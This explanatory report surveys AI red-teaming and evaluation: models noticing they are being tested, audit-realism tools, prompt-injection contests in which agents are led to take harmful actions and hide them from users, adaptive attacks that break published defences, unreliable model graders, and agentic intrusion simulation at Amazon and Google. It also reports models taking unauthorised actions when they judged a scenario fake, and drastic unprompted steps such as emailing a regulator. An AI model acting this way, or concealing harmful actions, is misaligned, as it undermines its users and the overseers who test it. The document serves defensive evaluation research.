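Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 showed significant awareness of being tested but did not always put this into words. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into plain language. In one simulated conversation, a user had come to depend on the model for emotional support over many months, and the model responded well. Nothing in the conversation mentioned grading, but the translations repeatedly described it as a scored exercise.

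Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. In other transcripts, the tool suggested that the model thought the situation was fake and took an unauthorised action anyway. A test may therefore exaggerate how often the model would do this in real use. Mistaking a real situation for a fake one would still be dangerous, and Anthropic's audit now scores that separately.

Anthropic began with two changes in Petri 2.0. A classifier checks each of the auditor's actions and sends back any that seem implausible to be rewritten, and researchers rewrote the seeds to include more concrete detail. Among Claude models, the two changes together reduced the rate at which targets recognised tests by a median of 47.3%, compared with 37.2% for the classifier alone and 21.7% for the new seeds alone. These figures count only suspicions that the models expressed.

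Some signs of a test have to stay; for example, a scenario about misusing secret information has to give the model secret information, however unusual that is. More realism can also weaken the test. Several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative after the changes, probably because some of them no longer noticed opportunities that now appeared later, among mundane material, so a lower score after such a change doesn't mean the model has become safer.

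*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested two further methods. The team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. In critique refinement, the auditor drafts several versions of each action, and a copy of the target criticises them and picks the most realistic. Dish, now an add-on to Petri, runs the target inside a real harness, such as Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, so the auditor no longer has to invent the tools and standing instructions.

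To measure realism, the researchers showed each target model one audit transcript and one real transcript and asked which was more realistic. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the model chose the audit. A model that couldn't tell the two apart would choose the audit about 50% of the time.

| Target | Broad scenarios, standard Petri | Broad scenarios, critique refinement | Coding scenarios, standard Petri | Coding scenarios, Dish |
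|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Both methods helped, but the models still usually picked out the audit. The improvements from Dish were statistically significant only for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Audits are easier to recognise in this comparison than in practice, where the model sees only one conversation and nobody asks whether it is genuine. Opus 4.8's 2% result therefore doesn't mean that it recognises 98% of audits while they are happening.

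The unusual subject matter of the audits explains only part of the gap. In another experiment, the researchers started audits with the opening messages of 50 real coding sessions and compared each audit with the original session. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, the models still chose the audit less than 20% of the time, even with the better of the two methods. More natural prompts may not be enough either. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* reports that giving Petri's auditor a generator whose prompts were hard to distinguish from real ones did not make the audits more realistic.

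Critique refinement also changed which problems the audits found. Sonnet 4.6 often refused harmful requests that the auditor stated openly in standard audits, but in the more realistic ones it more often went along with harm that was part of routine work. GPT-5.5 scored better in the realistic audits because much of its earlier misbehaviour involved drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, which the new scenarios did not provoke. Standard audits therefore missed some of Sonnet 4.6's weaknesses and probably made GPT-5.5 look more reckless than it would be in ordinary use.

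Critique refinement makes audits more realistic, but it cost about as much as running the auditor for 235 turns instead of 30. When Ahlqvist and colleagues spent the same amount on extra turns, they found more concerning behaviour, but in less realistic conversations. They recommend extra turns for finding as many problems as possible, and critique refinement when a model might be behaving well only because it recognises the test. The refined audits also strayed further from their seed instructions, especially with GPT-5.5. Because a copy of the target model helps write the test, a deceptive model could in principle steer the auditor away from what it is hiding, though the researchers saw no sign of this.

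## How people and automated attackers compare, and how successes are graded

Most of the results so far came from developers that tested their own models with their own attackers and graders. In public contests, hundreds or thousands of people attack models from competing companies under the same rules, and someone other than the developer decides which attacks succeeded.

### What the public contests found

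Gray Swan, the security firm whose trained attacker Anthropic uses, runs some of the largest contests on a website called the Arena. In one contest, held in March and April 2025, contestants tried to make AI agents break their rules in simulated workplaces, for example by opening another patient's medical records. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies sponsored the contest, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

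A second contest, in late 2025, dealt only with indirect prompt injection. Dziemian and colleagues set contestants a harder task, which was usually to make the agent carry out a harmful action without giving the user any sign of it in its final response.

| | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
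| Successes | more than 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes as a share of attempts | about 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Prize money | $171,800 | about $40,000 |

The two success rates are probably close by coincidence, since the models, scenarios and rules all differed. Zou and colleagues also give a success rate of 12.7% for the spring contest, measured per user session rather than per attempt. By that measure, indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct attacks 5.7%.

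Contestants succeeded against every model, even those against which few attempts worked. In the spring contest, they succeeded against every model in every scenario. In the later one, they succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in every scenario but against Claude Opus 4.5 in only about a third. Successes against each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, so contestants had not run out of working attacks when the contest ended.

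Contestants varied widely in skill. Dziemian and colleagues looked for groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in several scenarios. The largest group worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models, and all of its attacks came from one contestant. A contest's results may therefore depend more on whether a few very skilled people enter than on how many people enter.

The conditions favoured the attackers, who could read the conversation up to the injection and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. The organisers also asked companies to turn off any additional filters. However, the attackers controlled only one piece of text and could not follow up after the agent responded. Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, not as an estimate of how often real ones succeed.

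The contests are not fully independent of the developers, because AI companies help pay for them and helped design the scenarios, and Gray Swan sells testing to some of the same companies. But contestants did not know which model they were attacking, and the British and American government institutes received the full data from the second contest. Both facts make the results more credible than a company's account of its own tool.

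The injection contest has become a regular event. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from Reflection AI, reports that Gray Swan held five more rounds between early 2026 and August. On October 20, Gray Swan relaunched the Arena for agents with its largest contest yet, Indirect Prompt Injection Black. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI put up $300,000 in prizes, with new scenarios each week until November 2. Contestants attacked agents in the harnesses that customers use, with safeguards on, so this contest covered protections that the 2025 one had left out.

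The best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne with a talent for tricking chatbots. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacking agents takes more technical skill, and that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. The new Arena offers beginners' challenges and training certificates to bring in more people. If skilled contestants keep getting scarcer, a low number of successes will be hard to interpret, because the agents may have improved or the best attackers may have stayed away.

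### People and programs against the same defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful comparison of people with automated attackers. Its researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The inventors of most of these defences had reported near-zero attack success rates, often after testing only against a fixed set of known attacks.

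Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each defence. Their main automated attackers were a language model trained with reinforcement learning and a search program that repeatedly revised its most promising attempts. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time:

- Two defences add wording to the prompt to keep the model on its task. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against them, but the search program succeeded more than 95% of the time.
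- A model trained to resist injections went from 2% against fixed attacks to 96% against the search program.
- Of four filters that look for malicious text, three failed more than 90% of the time and the best failed 71% of the time.
- One defence relies on a hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know about. The search program succeeded 76% of the time without knowing about the check and 95% of the time once it did.

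Google had found the same pattern when old attacks mostly failed against Gemini 2.5 and new ones did not. The contest data suggest one reason fixed test sets can be misleading. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model, but none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. Most of the attacks in the set had originally beaten weaker models, so a strong model can score well on such a set without facing many attacks that were likely to work on it.

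A fixed set of attacks is still informative when a model fails it, because the failure shows that the model is vulnerable. Nasr and colleagues make a similar point about their own attackers, and warn developers that resisting those attackers does not prove a defence works.

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest in which more than 500 people attacked some of the same defences for $20,000 in prizes. People broke every scenario. On a selected subset, the search program succeeded 69% of the time, while people collectively succeeded 100%. They conclude that developers cannot yet rely on automated attackers alone.

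"Collectively" here means that a scenario counted as broken if any contestant succeeded. In most challenges, fewer than 10% of submissions worked. At a success rate of 2%, 200 independent submissions would include at least one success about 98% of the time. So the result shows that a large group of people can find attacks a program misses, but not that a typical contestant is a better attacker than the program. To test that, researchers would have to give both sides the same number of attempts or the same budget.

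OpenAI reports figures of 84% for GPT-Red and 13% for people, which seem to suggest the opposite. However, GPT-Red is a newer attacker, and it is unclear what the 13% measures.

### An agent that plans, attacks and scores

Automated attackers still need someone to choose the methods and set up the test. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, May 2026), from the security company Dreadnode, describes an agent that does this work from requests in ordinary language. A person names a target and the harms to look for, and the agent chooses from more than 45 attack methods, 450 ways of altering a prompt and 130 ways of scoring a reply. It then writes the test program, runs it and summarises the results.

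The researchers tested the agent on Llama Scout, a model that Meta released in 2025. The agent pursued 68 harmful goals through 674 attacks, without anyone writing code. The attacks took 7,727 trials and about three hours, and the paper reports an attack success rate of about 85%.

The 85% success rate appears to be the number of "findings", 573, divided by the 674 attacks. The paper also breaks the attacks down into 401 full jailbreaks, 20 cases of partial compliance and 253 refusals. Of the findings, 152 had low severity. Removing them leaves 421, the same as the number of full and partial jailbreaks combined, so the 152 were probably refusals that the scoring system counted as findings. Without them, the success rate falls to 62%, and full jailbreaks alone make up just under 60% of attacks.

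Even the lower figures depend on the grader. The same model, Kimi K2, wrote the attacks and scored the replies. If it wrongly treats a set of instructions as workable, it may make that mistake in both roles. The attacks also use the scores to choose what to try next, so they can drift towards replies that score well without being harmful. Nasr and colleagues saw this when one of their attackers learned to score highly in a way that did not reflect how well the defence worked, so they checked all their successful attacks by hand.

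Repeated trials make the problem worse. Each attack on Llama Scout took about 11 trials on average. If the grader wrongly marks 5% of harmless replies as successful attacks, and its errors are independent, an attack that never succeeds would still appear to succeed at least once in 11 trials about 43% of the time (1 − 0.95^11). The paper gives no error rate for Kimi K2 as a grader, so readers can't tell how much this affected the results. Dreadnode's software lets people correct a score and then recalculates the totals, and Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that model graders can inflate scores.

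They also acknowledge that they did not compare the agent's choice of methods with an expert's, so their claim that the agent reduces weeks of work to hours rests on their experience, not on a controlled test. The claim is plausible, since the agent assembled and ran hundreds of attacks without human-written code. But the case study is much stronger evidence of the labour an agent can save than of how vulnerable Llama Scout is.

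### Why rare successes are hard to count

The hypothetical example below shows how false positives make up a larger share of the counted successes as real successes become rarer. An attacker makes 10,000 attempts. The grader recognises 90% of the real successes and wrongly counts 2% of the failures as successes.

| Real successes | Real successes the grader counts | Failures the grader counts | Measured success rate | Share of counted successes that are real |
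|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 100 | 46.0% | 98% |
| 500 | 450 | 190 | 6.4% | 70% |
| 50 | 45 | 199 | 2.4% | 18% |
| 10 | 9 | 200 | 2.1% | 4% |

The grader is equally accurate in every row, but almost all the attempts in the lower rows are failures, so it produces about 200 false positives there no matter how few attacks really succeed. Between the last two rows, the true success rate falls by 80% but the measured rate hardly changes, so a developer that had made this much improvement would barely see it in the results.

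Researchers who know the grader's error rates can recover the true rate by rearranging the earlier formula for grader error. With m as the measured rate, and s and f as the 90% and 2% in this example, the true rate is

(m − f) / (s − f)

In the third row, this gives (2.44% − 2%) / (90% − 2%), or 0.5%, which is correct. But the answer is very sensitive to f. If researchers estimated f by checking 1,000 failures by hand, their margin of error would be about 0.9 percentage points, larger than the rate they were trying to measure.

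People can read all 244 attempts that the grader counted as successes and discard the false ones, but five real successes would remain among the 9,756 attempts that the grader rejected. A random sample of 500 rejected attempts would miss all five about three times in four. Human review can therefore remove false positives with fairly little work, but finding the successes that a grader missed takes far more.

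### How accurate model graders are

Real graders make both kinds of error. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues applied eight common graders to the same replies from two older Meta models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, in *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026). For one type of attack, the measured success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the grader and the model. One of the researchers labelled the 1,040 replies to that attack by hand and found 48 real successes. The table compares four of the graders with those labels.

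| Grader | Real successes found, out of 48 | Failures counted as successes | Share of counted successes that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 41 | 27 | 60% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 45 | 20 | 69% |
| HarmBench classifier | 27 | 6 | 82% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 13 | 45 | 22% |

The choice of grader could reverse a comparison. The HarmBench classifier made Llama 2 look more vulnerable than Llama 3 (4.4% versus 1.9%), while OpenAI's moderation tool made it look less vulnerable (3.5% versus 7.7%). Human labels gave 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3, which is not a statistically significant difference.

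Some of these disagreements were mistakes, such as when OpenAI's tool flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. Others came from different definitions of harm. The same tool, for example, has no category for misinformation, which accounts for 23 of its 35 misses. Only five of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none.

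The success rate also depends on the cutoff for counting a reply as a success. When one grader scored replies from 1 to 5, the success rate was 4.6% counting scores of 3 and above, but 1.3% counting only 5s. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret if the paper doesn't report the cutoff.

Researchers often defend a grader by reporting how often it agrees with people, but this can be misleading when successes are rare. OpenAI's tool agreed with the human labels on 92% of the replies. A grader that called every attack a failure would have agreed on 95% and found nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

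κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. OpenAI's tool scored 0.21. The best grader, a language model with explicit criteria for harm in its prompt, scored 0.81. These scores depend on one person's labels, which Wan and colleagues do not treat as the final truth.

Even kappa does not separate a grader's false positives from its false negatives. *MultiBreak* (2026), which presents a set of multi-turn jailbreaks, compares two graders with human judgements. The grader with higher agreement and kappa also produced more false positives. Anyone measuring a low success rate would need to know both error rates.

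Those error rates also change with the material, so a grader's published error rate is a poor guide to how it will do on a different test. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four graders on 100 replies, half of them harmful, and the graders wrongly flagged 10% to 22% of the harmless ones. The HarmBench classifier had the highest rate, 22%, but in Wan and colleagues' test it wrongly flagged only 6 of 992 failures, or 0.6%. A likely reason is that most of those failures were easy to recognise, since all eight graders rejected 918 of the 1,040 replies.

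Style alone can mislead a grader. When Eiras and colleagues had a model rewrite the replies as stories, the share of harmful replies that the HarmBench classifier missed rose from 12% to 36%, although a human reviewer's labels stayed the same. When they altered the replies to fool the graders but left the harmful content in place, one grader missed every harmful reply. The sample had only 50 harmful replies, so the percentages are rough, but changes this large are unlikely to be chance.

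*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a much larger test, with 6,642 human labels of replies to attacks on four models. On average, four graders did only slightly better than chance. The test was harder than grading all replies would be, because the researchers kept only those that another grader had already flagged as harmful, which removed the easy refusals. But flagged replies determine the reported success rate, so errors on them matter most.

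The same paper shows that an attack that makes many attempts can appear to succeed because of grading errors. One method, which made as many as 10,000 attempts per request, had the highest measured success rate of the methods compared, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false positives. Combining several graders did not solve the problem, because they often agreed on the wrong answer.

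### Checks that reduce grading errors

The most reliable check is whether the attack had its intended effect. In the late 2025 contest, a program verified in 39 of the 41 scenarios that the agent had taken the harmful action. Microsoft's agents for finding software flaws similarly prove that a flaw is real by triggering it.

Checking the agent's actions does not show whether its final response hid the attack, so Dziemian and colleagues also used a model grader to test for concealment in most scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about half of those also passed the concealment test, for an overall success rate of 8.5%. Only about a quarter of Claude Opus 4.5's harmful actions passed, so its overall rate of 0.5% implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro was therefore about 17 times as vulnerable as Opus 4.5 under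 the contest's rules, but only about eight times as vulnerable if concealment doesn't count. The researchers took the pass mark for concealment from earlier contests and did not test it on the new data.

The automatic check in Nasr and colleagues' contest sometimes failed, so people ruled on appeals. The UK AI Security Institute offered expert rulings in the spring 2025 contest. Appeals mostly correct wrong rejections, because contestants with prize money at stake will challenge those but have little reason to report an undeserved success. To get an accurate success rate, organisers would also have to review a sample of the attacks they accepted.

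Repeating a successful attack can show whether it works reliably or succeeded by chance, which a count of successful attacks doesn't show. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed. Those failures don't prove that the first successes were grading errors, because a model's behaviour varies between runs.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged replies to each request before concluding that a model has failed. If half of all flagged replies are real successes and the grader's errors are independent, at least one of four flagged replies will be real about 94% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because a grader that misjudges one reply to a request is likely to misjudge similar replies.

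Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a grader's errors separately for each model and each type of attack. For example, an older Claude model had an unusual way of responding safely that graders often misclassified as harmful compliance.

Human reviewers can also misjudge answers outside their expertise. Wan and colleagues found that someone with programming experience could judge whether code would work, but might accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country as plausible. They therefore suggest that researchers check their grader against a small set of human labels and report the labelers' expertise.

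## Agents that simulate intrusions at Amazon and Google

A break-in on a company's network usually leaves a record in the logs of the machines involved. Security software checks these logs against detection rules, which describe suspicious patterns, and raises an alert when it finds a match. A rule that is too narrow misses intruders who vary their methods, while one that is too broad produces so many false alarms that analysts stop paying attention.

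Amazon has built agents that attack copies of its own systems to find gaps in these rules and close them. The head of Google's red teams recommends building an agent that simulates a whole intrusion, to find out whether defenders could stop an AI attacker in time.

### How Amazon's system works

Autonomous Threat Analysis (ATA) began at an internal Amazon hackathon in August 2024, where engineers built a prototype in 48 hours. Amazon reports that the prototype found a gap in a detection rule and wrote a better version. The company disclosed the system in November 2025. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon details internal ATA cybersecurity automation system* (2025) describes ATA as a way to find vulnerabilities in Amazon's infrastructure, but in most of the examples in Amazon's own account, ATA takes a technique that intruders use and checks whether defenders would notice it.

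Specialised agents divide the work, and each one's output becomes the next one's input. A cycle runs roughly as follows:

1. Red-team agents devise variants of a technique.
2. They run real commands on temporary machines that imitate Amazon's production systems but have no connection to them and hold no customer data.
3. If a command fails, the agents study the error and try again. They usually succeed within three further attempts.
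4. Blue-team agents search the resulting logs to see whether the existing rules caught each variant.
5. If a variant got through, they write a new or improved rule and test it on the logs.
6. A person decides whether the change goes into production.

Language models sometimes report doing things they haven't done. Running the commands guards against this, because a red-team agent's claim that an attack worked must be backed by a timestamped log from a particular machine. But the log only proves that the command ran on a copy of the system. The real system may differ, and a real intruder may choose another method.

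Amazon says ATA uses "adversarial multiagent reinforcement learning", which sounds like the self-play that produced GPT-Red. However, Amazon doesn't explain what it rewards the agents for, or whether it retrains the models behind them. It reports improvements to the detection rules, but not to the agents.

### The time saved

Amazon says ATA cuts a cycle from weeks of manual work to about four hours, a 96% reduction. That would mean the manual process took about 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks for one person. Amazon doesn't explain how it measured the manual work, or whether the four hours include the time a person needs to approve the result.

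Much of the gain comes from ATA running 10 to 30 variants at once. It takes one to three hours to test a single rule. SiliconANGLE reports more than 200 techniques in 90 minutes. In another test, the agents worked through a multi-step intrusion, from exploring the network to breaking in and moving between machines, and found two opportunities for new detection rules in under an hour.

These figures show that ATA is fast, but they show little about how much safer it has made Amazon. The company has not published how many rules ATA has improved, how many of its proposals people rejected, or whether any of the new rules has caught a real intruder. As with prompts, a large set of variants may contain few distinct ideas.

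### What the perfect score measured

Amazon's main example concerns reverse shells, a common type of attack in which a compromised machine opens a connection to the intruder's server and then takes commands from it. The red-team agents first ran 37 working variants written in the programming language Python. Amazon used what it learned from them for a more focused test of one detection rule, in which ATA generated 64 variants and wrote an improved rule. The new rule scored 1.00 for both precision and recall, which have standard definitions:

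precision = correct alerts / all alerts

recall = attacks that raise an alert / all attacks

A perfect score on both means the rule caught every attack in the test and raised no false alarms. SiliconANGLE shortened this to "100% effective", but the test set consisted of only the 64 variants and one hour of audit data from Amazon's production systems.

One strength of the test is that ATA launched the attacks itself, so it could count any that the rule missed. In ordinary security work, recall is very hard to measure because nobody knows how many attacks went unnoticed.

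ATA apparently tested the rule on the same 64 variants it had used to develop it, so, as with Gemini 2.5, success against familiar attacks is a poor guide to performance against unfamiliar ones. Even if the 64 variants had been a new random sample of what intruders do, a rule that missed one attack in 50 would have had a 27% chance of catching them all (0.98^64). Real intruders also don't choose at random, and if they can find out which variants raise an alert, they will use others.

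Amazon adds that the improvement was consistent over several independent runs. This is good evidence that ATA can reliably write a rule that fits its own variants. It would be more useful to test the rule from one run on the variants from another, and Amazon may already have the data to do this. Variants written by people or by a different model would be a harder test.

The precision score depends heavily on the single hour of production data. If the new rule raised one false alarm a day across the company, it would have about a 96% chance of raising none in a given hour, so it would probably get a perfect score. But if a real attack of this type happened once a year, only one alert in 366 would be genuine. The test included 64 attacks alongside an hour of normal activity, a far higher proportion of attacks than any defender sees in practice. An hour could also miss software that runs only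 at night or at the end of the month.

Amazon does not give the old rule's scores on the same test, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The new rule is probably better, since ATA built it to cover more variants, but its score of 1.00 on this test is not an estimate of how many future attacks it will catch.

### Evidence from other rule-writing systems

Another Amazon system gives some idea of how far tests written by a model can be trusted. *RuleForge* (Garg, Hager and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, uses language models to write detection rules from public descriptions of software flaws. In 2025, the main US database published over 15 times as many high-severity flaws as an internal team could write rules for by hand.

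RuleForge writes five versions of each rule and can revise each version up to five times. A model then generates ten test web requests, seven malicious and three harmless, and a rule passes if it classifies at least eight correctly. This is a weak test of false alarms, because a rule that caught every attack but also flagged half of all harmless requests would pass seven times out of eight (1 − 0.5^3).

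AWS therefore added a second check, in which a critic model estimates how likely the rule is to miss attacks or to flag the wrong thing. In an experiment with 50 flaws, the critic's scores and feedback reduced false positives by 67% compared with using the invented requests alone, without reducing the number of good rules.

Where possible, RuleForge next tests the rule on real web traffic, using a sample of up to five billion records a month. The rule must match between 10 and 500 internet addresses, and more than 70% of them must already have a bad reputation.

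ATA's attacks are better test cases than RuleForge's invented requests, because they ran on real machines and produced real logs. But ATA's published check against ordinary activity was much shorter than RuleForge's, and rules that look perfect in the laboratory often raise false alarms on ordinary activity.

Garg and colleagues also found that models were overconfident about their own work. When asked to rate its confidence in a rule it had just written, the model always answered between 0.7 and 0.9, which did not help separate good rules from bad ones. Asking about specific faults worked better, producing a score that ranked a good rule above a bad one about 75% of the time. On nine rules that experts also examined, the model's reasoning matched theirs in six cases and missed problems in the other three. Nine rules are too few for a firm conclusion, but the missed problems are a reason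 to keep people in the process.

AWS limited the number of flaws that RuleForge processed so that its output would not overwhelm the engineers who review the rules. ATA also ends with human approval, so if it produces proposals in hours instead of weeks, reviewers could easily become the slowest part of the process.

*Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* (Bertiger, Filar and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that would make ATA's results easier to interpret. The researchers work for Sublime Security, which uses an agent to write rules that detect malicious email. To test the agent, they remove one human-written rule from its reference material, give it an email that the rule had caught, and have it write its own rule. They then compare the two rules on a large collection of expert-labelled emails. This compares the agent with a human expert on a problem whose answer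 it hasn't seen, although the expert had more examples to work from.

Bertiger and colleagues also score rules higher for catching attacks that no other rule catches. Amazon's recall figure doesn't account for this. A new rule could catch all 64 variants and still add nothing if other rules already caught them. Bertiger and colleagues penalise rules that look for exact details, such as a particular address, because an attacker can easily change them, and prefer rules based on behaviour.

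This matters more as attackers start to use language models. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, expect attack patterns to become harder to establish and to go out of date sooner. They cite malware documented by Google in 2025 that prompts a Gemini model to rewrite the malware's code every hour. A system like ATA can write new rules quickly, which could help defenders keep up, but only if those rules also detect variants it hasn't tried.

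An independent test of ATA may become possible. In September 2026, Amazon became a founding sponsor of a research programme at Carnegie Mellon University that is developing a neutral environment where complete attack and defence systems can compete. Eli Fisher of AWS told CyLab (2026), the university's security institute, that the field is still working out how to evaluate such systems. Amazon could enter ATA to find out how well the rules hold up against attackers it did not build, but it has not announced plans to do so.

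### Why Google's red team wants an attacking agent

Most of ATA's published results concern whether an alarm goes off. *The Evolving Role of the Red Team* (Fabian, 2026) is more about what happens afterwards. Daniel Fabian, who leads Google's red teams, argues that defenders' biggest blind spot is an attacker who uses agents, and that a red team can best prepare them by building an agent that attacks the same way. A manual exercise may use the same techniques as an AI attacker, but it can't match the AI's speed or number of simultaneous attacks.

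Fabian expects some attackers to adopt agents sooner than others. Criminals who extort ransoms, or who break into networks and sell the access, make money from volume. They can accept an agent that sometimes makes mistakes, because it saves labour and there are always more victims. An attacker with one valuable target has more to lose, because an unpredictable agent might set off an alarm and waste expensive tools or access that took months to gain.

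The article predicts that agents will make several kinds of attack cheaper, including scams in which a fake persona slowly wins a victim's trust and attacks that reach a company through its software suppliers. Custom tools will also become cheap enough to throw away, so attackers may worry less about defenders discovering them. Agents should also be good at spotting ordinary carelessness, such as weak passwords and accounts with too many permissions. That last prediction is probably the most useful, because companies can fix these problems now.

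Fabian also expected open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, to match the cybersecurity abilities of August's leading models within 6 to 12 months. Developers of closed models can refuse dangerous requests and monitor their users, but no developer can do either once someone is running a modified open model on private machines.

Fabian thinks defenders also have advantages, because they know their own networks and can use the same AI tools before attackers do. The first advantage depends on good records, since an agent can learn a network quickly by reading internal documentation. The second applies more to Google, which develops its own models, than to a hospital that gets new tools at about the same time as everyone else.

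### How the predictions have fared

Fabian acknowledged that there was little concrete intelligence about attackers' agents and called the predictions extrapolations. Some evidence already partly conflicted with the idea that careful attackers would hold back from using agents. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe a campaign, detected by Anthropic in September 2025, in which a group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code against about 30 organisations. AI agents did 80% to 90% of the work. State-sponsored groups are usually among the more selective attackers, but this one was pursuing many targets at once, and Fabian expects agents to be most attractive for that kind of campaign.

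In August 2026, Fabian thought defenders still had a short time to prepare. Three months later, Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) said that the era of autonomous attacks had arrived. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the attackers' tools gave up stealth for speed and left noisy traces, but succeeded on their own.

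This case fits the prediction that some attackers would trade precision for speed. It is weaker evidence that AI attackers in general are noisy, because defenders are more likely to discover the noisy ones. It suggests that red teams should test against both a fast, clumsy agent and a slower one that tries to stay hidden.

### From single tasks to a whole intrusion

Fabian doesn't think a red team has to build a fully autonomous attacker at once. The article proposes three steps:

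1. Automate one part of a manual exercise, such as exploring the network, gaining access or moving between machines.
2. Turn each automated part into a reusable subagent, and add more with every exercise.
3. Connect the subagents through an orchestrator, a program that coordinates them, so that together they can carry out a simulated attack from start to finish.

This order makes sense because each subagent is useful before the next one exists, and people can check its work while they still control the rest of the exercise. Reliability becomes a bigger problem when the team connects the subagents. If an intrusion has five stages and the agent completes each one 90% of the time, it completes the whole intrusion only 59% of the time (0.9^5).

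The blue team may also think its defences worked when a simulated intrusion failed because of a mistake in the agent's own code. To avoid this, the red team would have to record why each attempt ended and count only those that a defence stopped as successes for the blue team.

Outside evidence suggests the plan is feasible, at least against easy targets. According to Mittelsteadt and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute found in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 could both complete a simulated 32-step intrusion without human help. The institute stressed that the simulated network was small and weakly defended. A large company's network is much harder to navigate, and someone is usually monitoring it.

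Over two weeks, staff at the institute, AISI, also used several such leading models to look for insecure settings in a staging copy of its own research platform, and they found and fixed several real problems. This is closer to Fabian's first step than to his last, because a team of specialists ran the search. But it shows that an organisation can get useful results from general-purpose models long before it has an autonomous attacker.

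In the August article, Fabian suggests a direction for other red teams and predicts that a red team will have a robust system after "a handful of operations", but reports no results to show that the approach works. The article does not include a success rate, a comparison with human red teamers or an example of a weakness that an agent found. Google was already working on AI attackers in March, so it may have unpublished results.

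### Whether defenders can react in time

Fabian puts three questions to defenders. Two concern speed: whether their systems detect an intruder in close to real time, and whether the response has to wait for a person. The condition for stopping an intruder is simple:

time to raise an alert + time to respond < time the intruder needs

Suppose an agent needs 20 minutes to find and copy a set of files. A detection rule raises an alert after two minutes, but an analyst doesn't open it for half an hour, so the agent gets the files even though the rule worked. If software cut off the compromised machine within a minute of the alert, the same rule would be enough.

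ATA's four-hour cycle shortens the time needed to write a rule before an intrusion but not the time needed to respond during one, so it doesn't solve this problem. SiliconANGLE reported in 2025 that Amazon planned to extend ATA to real-time incident response. AWS now offers customers a preview of a product that investigates threats and recommends responses. A person has to approve each action at first, and the customer decides when to let the product act alone.

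That decision depends on how often the rules are wrong. A false alarm that reaches an analyst wastes a few minutes, but one that triggers an automatic response could shut down a working system. A company that wants to respond automatically therefore needs much better evidence of the rules' precision than one hour of data can provide.

Detection is valuable even when it is far from perfect, because an intruder who fails at a stage has to try again and risks exposure each time. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite modelling in which modest improvements in detection greatly reduce an attacker's chances. A simple version shows why. Let p be the chance that an attempt at one stage succeeds, and d the chance that a failed attempt leads defenders to find and remove the intruder. If the intruder keeps trying until one or the other happens, the chance of getting through the stage is

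p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

With p at 50% and five stages, an intruder completes the whole attack about 78% of the time if d is 5%, 40% if d is 20%, and 13% if d is 50%. This assumes that defenders remove the intruder before the next attempt, which a fast agent makes difficult. A red-teaming agent could measure d under realistic conditions. A company would learn more from that measurement than from a list of techniques its rules recognise.

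### Telling malicious agents from employees' agents

Fabian also asks whether defenders can distinguish an attacker's agent from the agents that employees use. Both may read large amounts of documentation and act faster than a person could. Mittelsteadt and colleagues point out that a malicious agent can use the same legitimate tools and interfaces as a company's authorised agents, so a rule based on unusual speed or tool use could flag authorised agents by mistake. Fabian adds that anything a company builds to help its own agents work efficiently will also help an intruder's agents.

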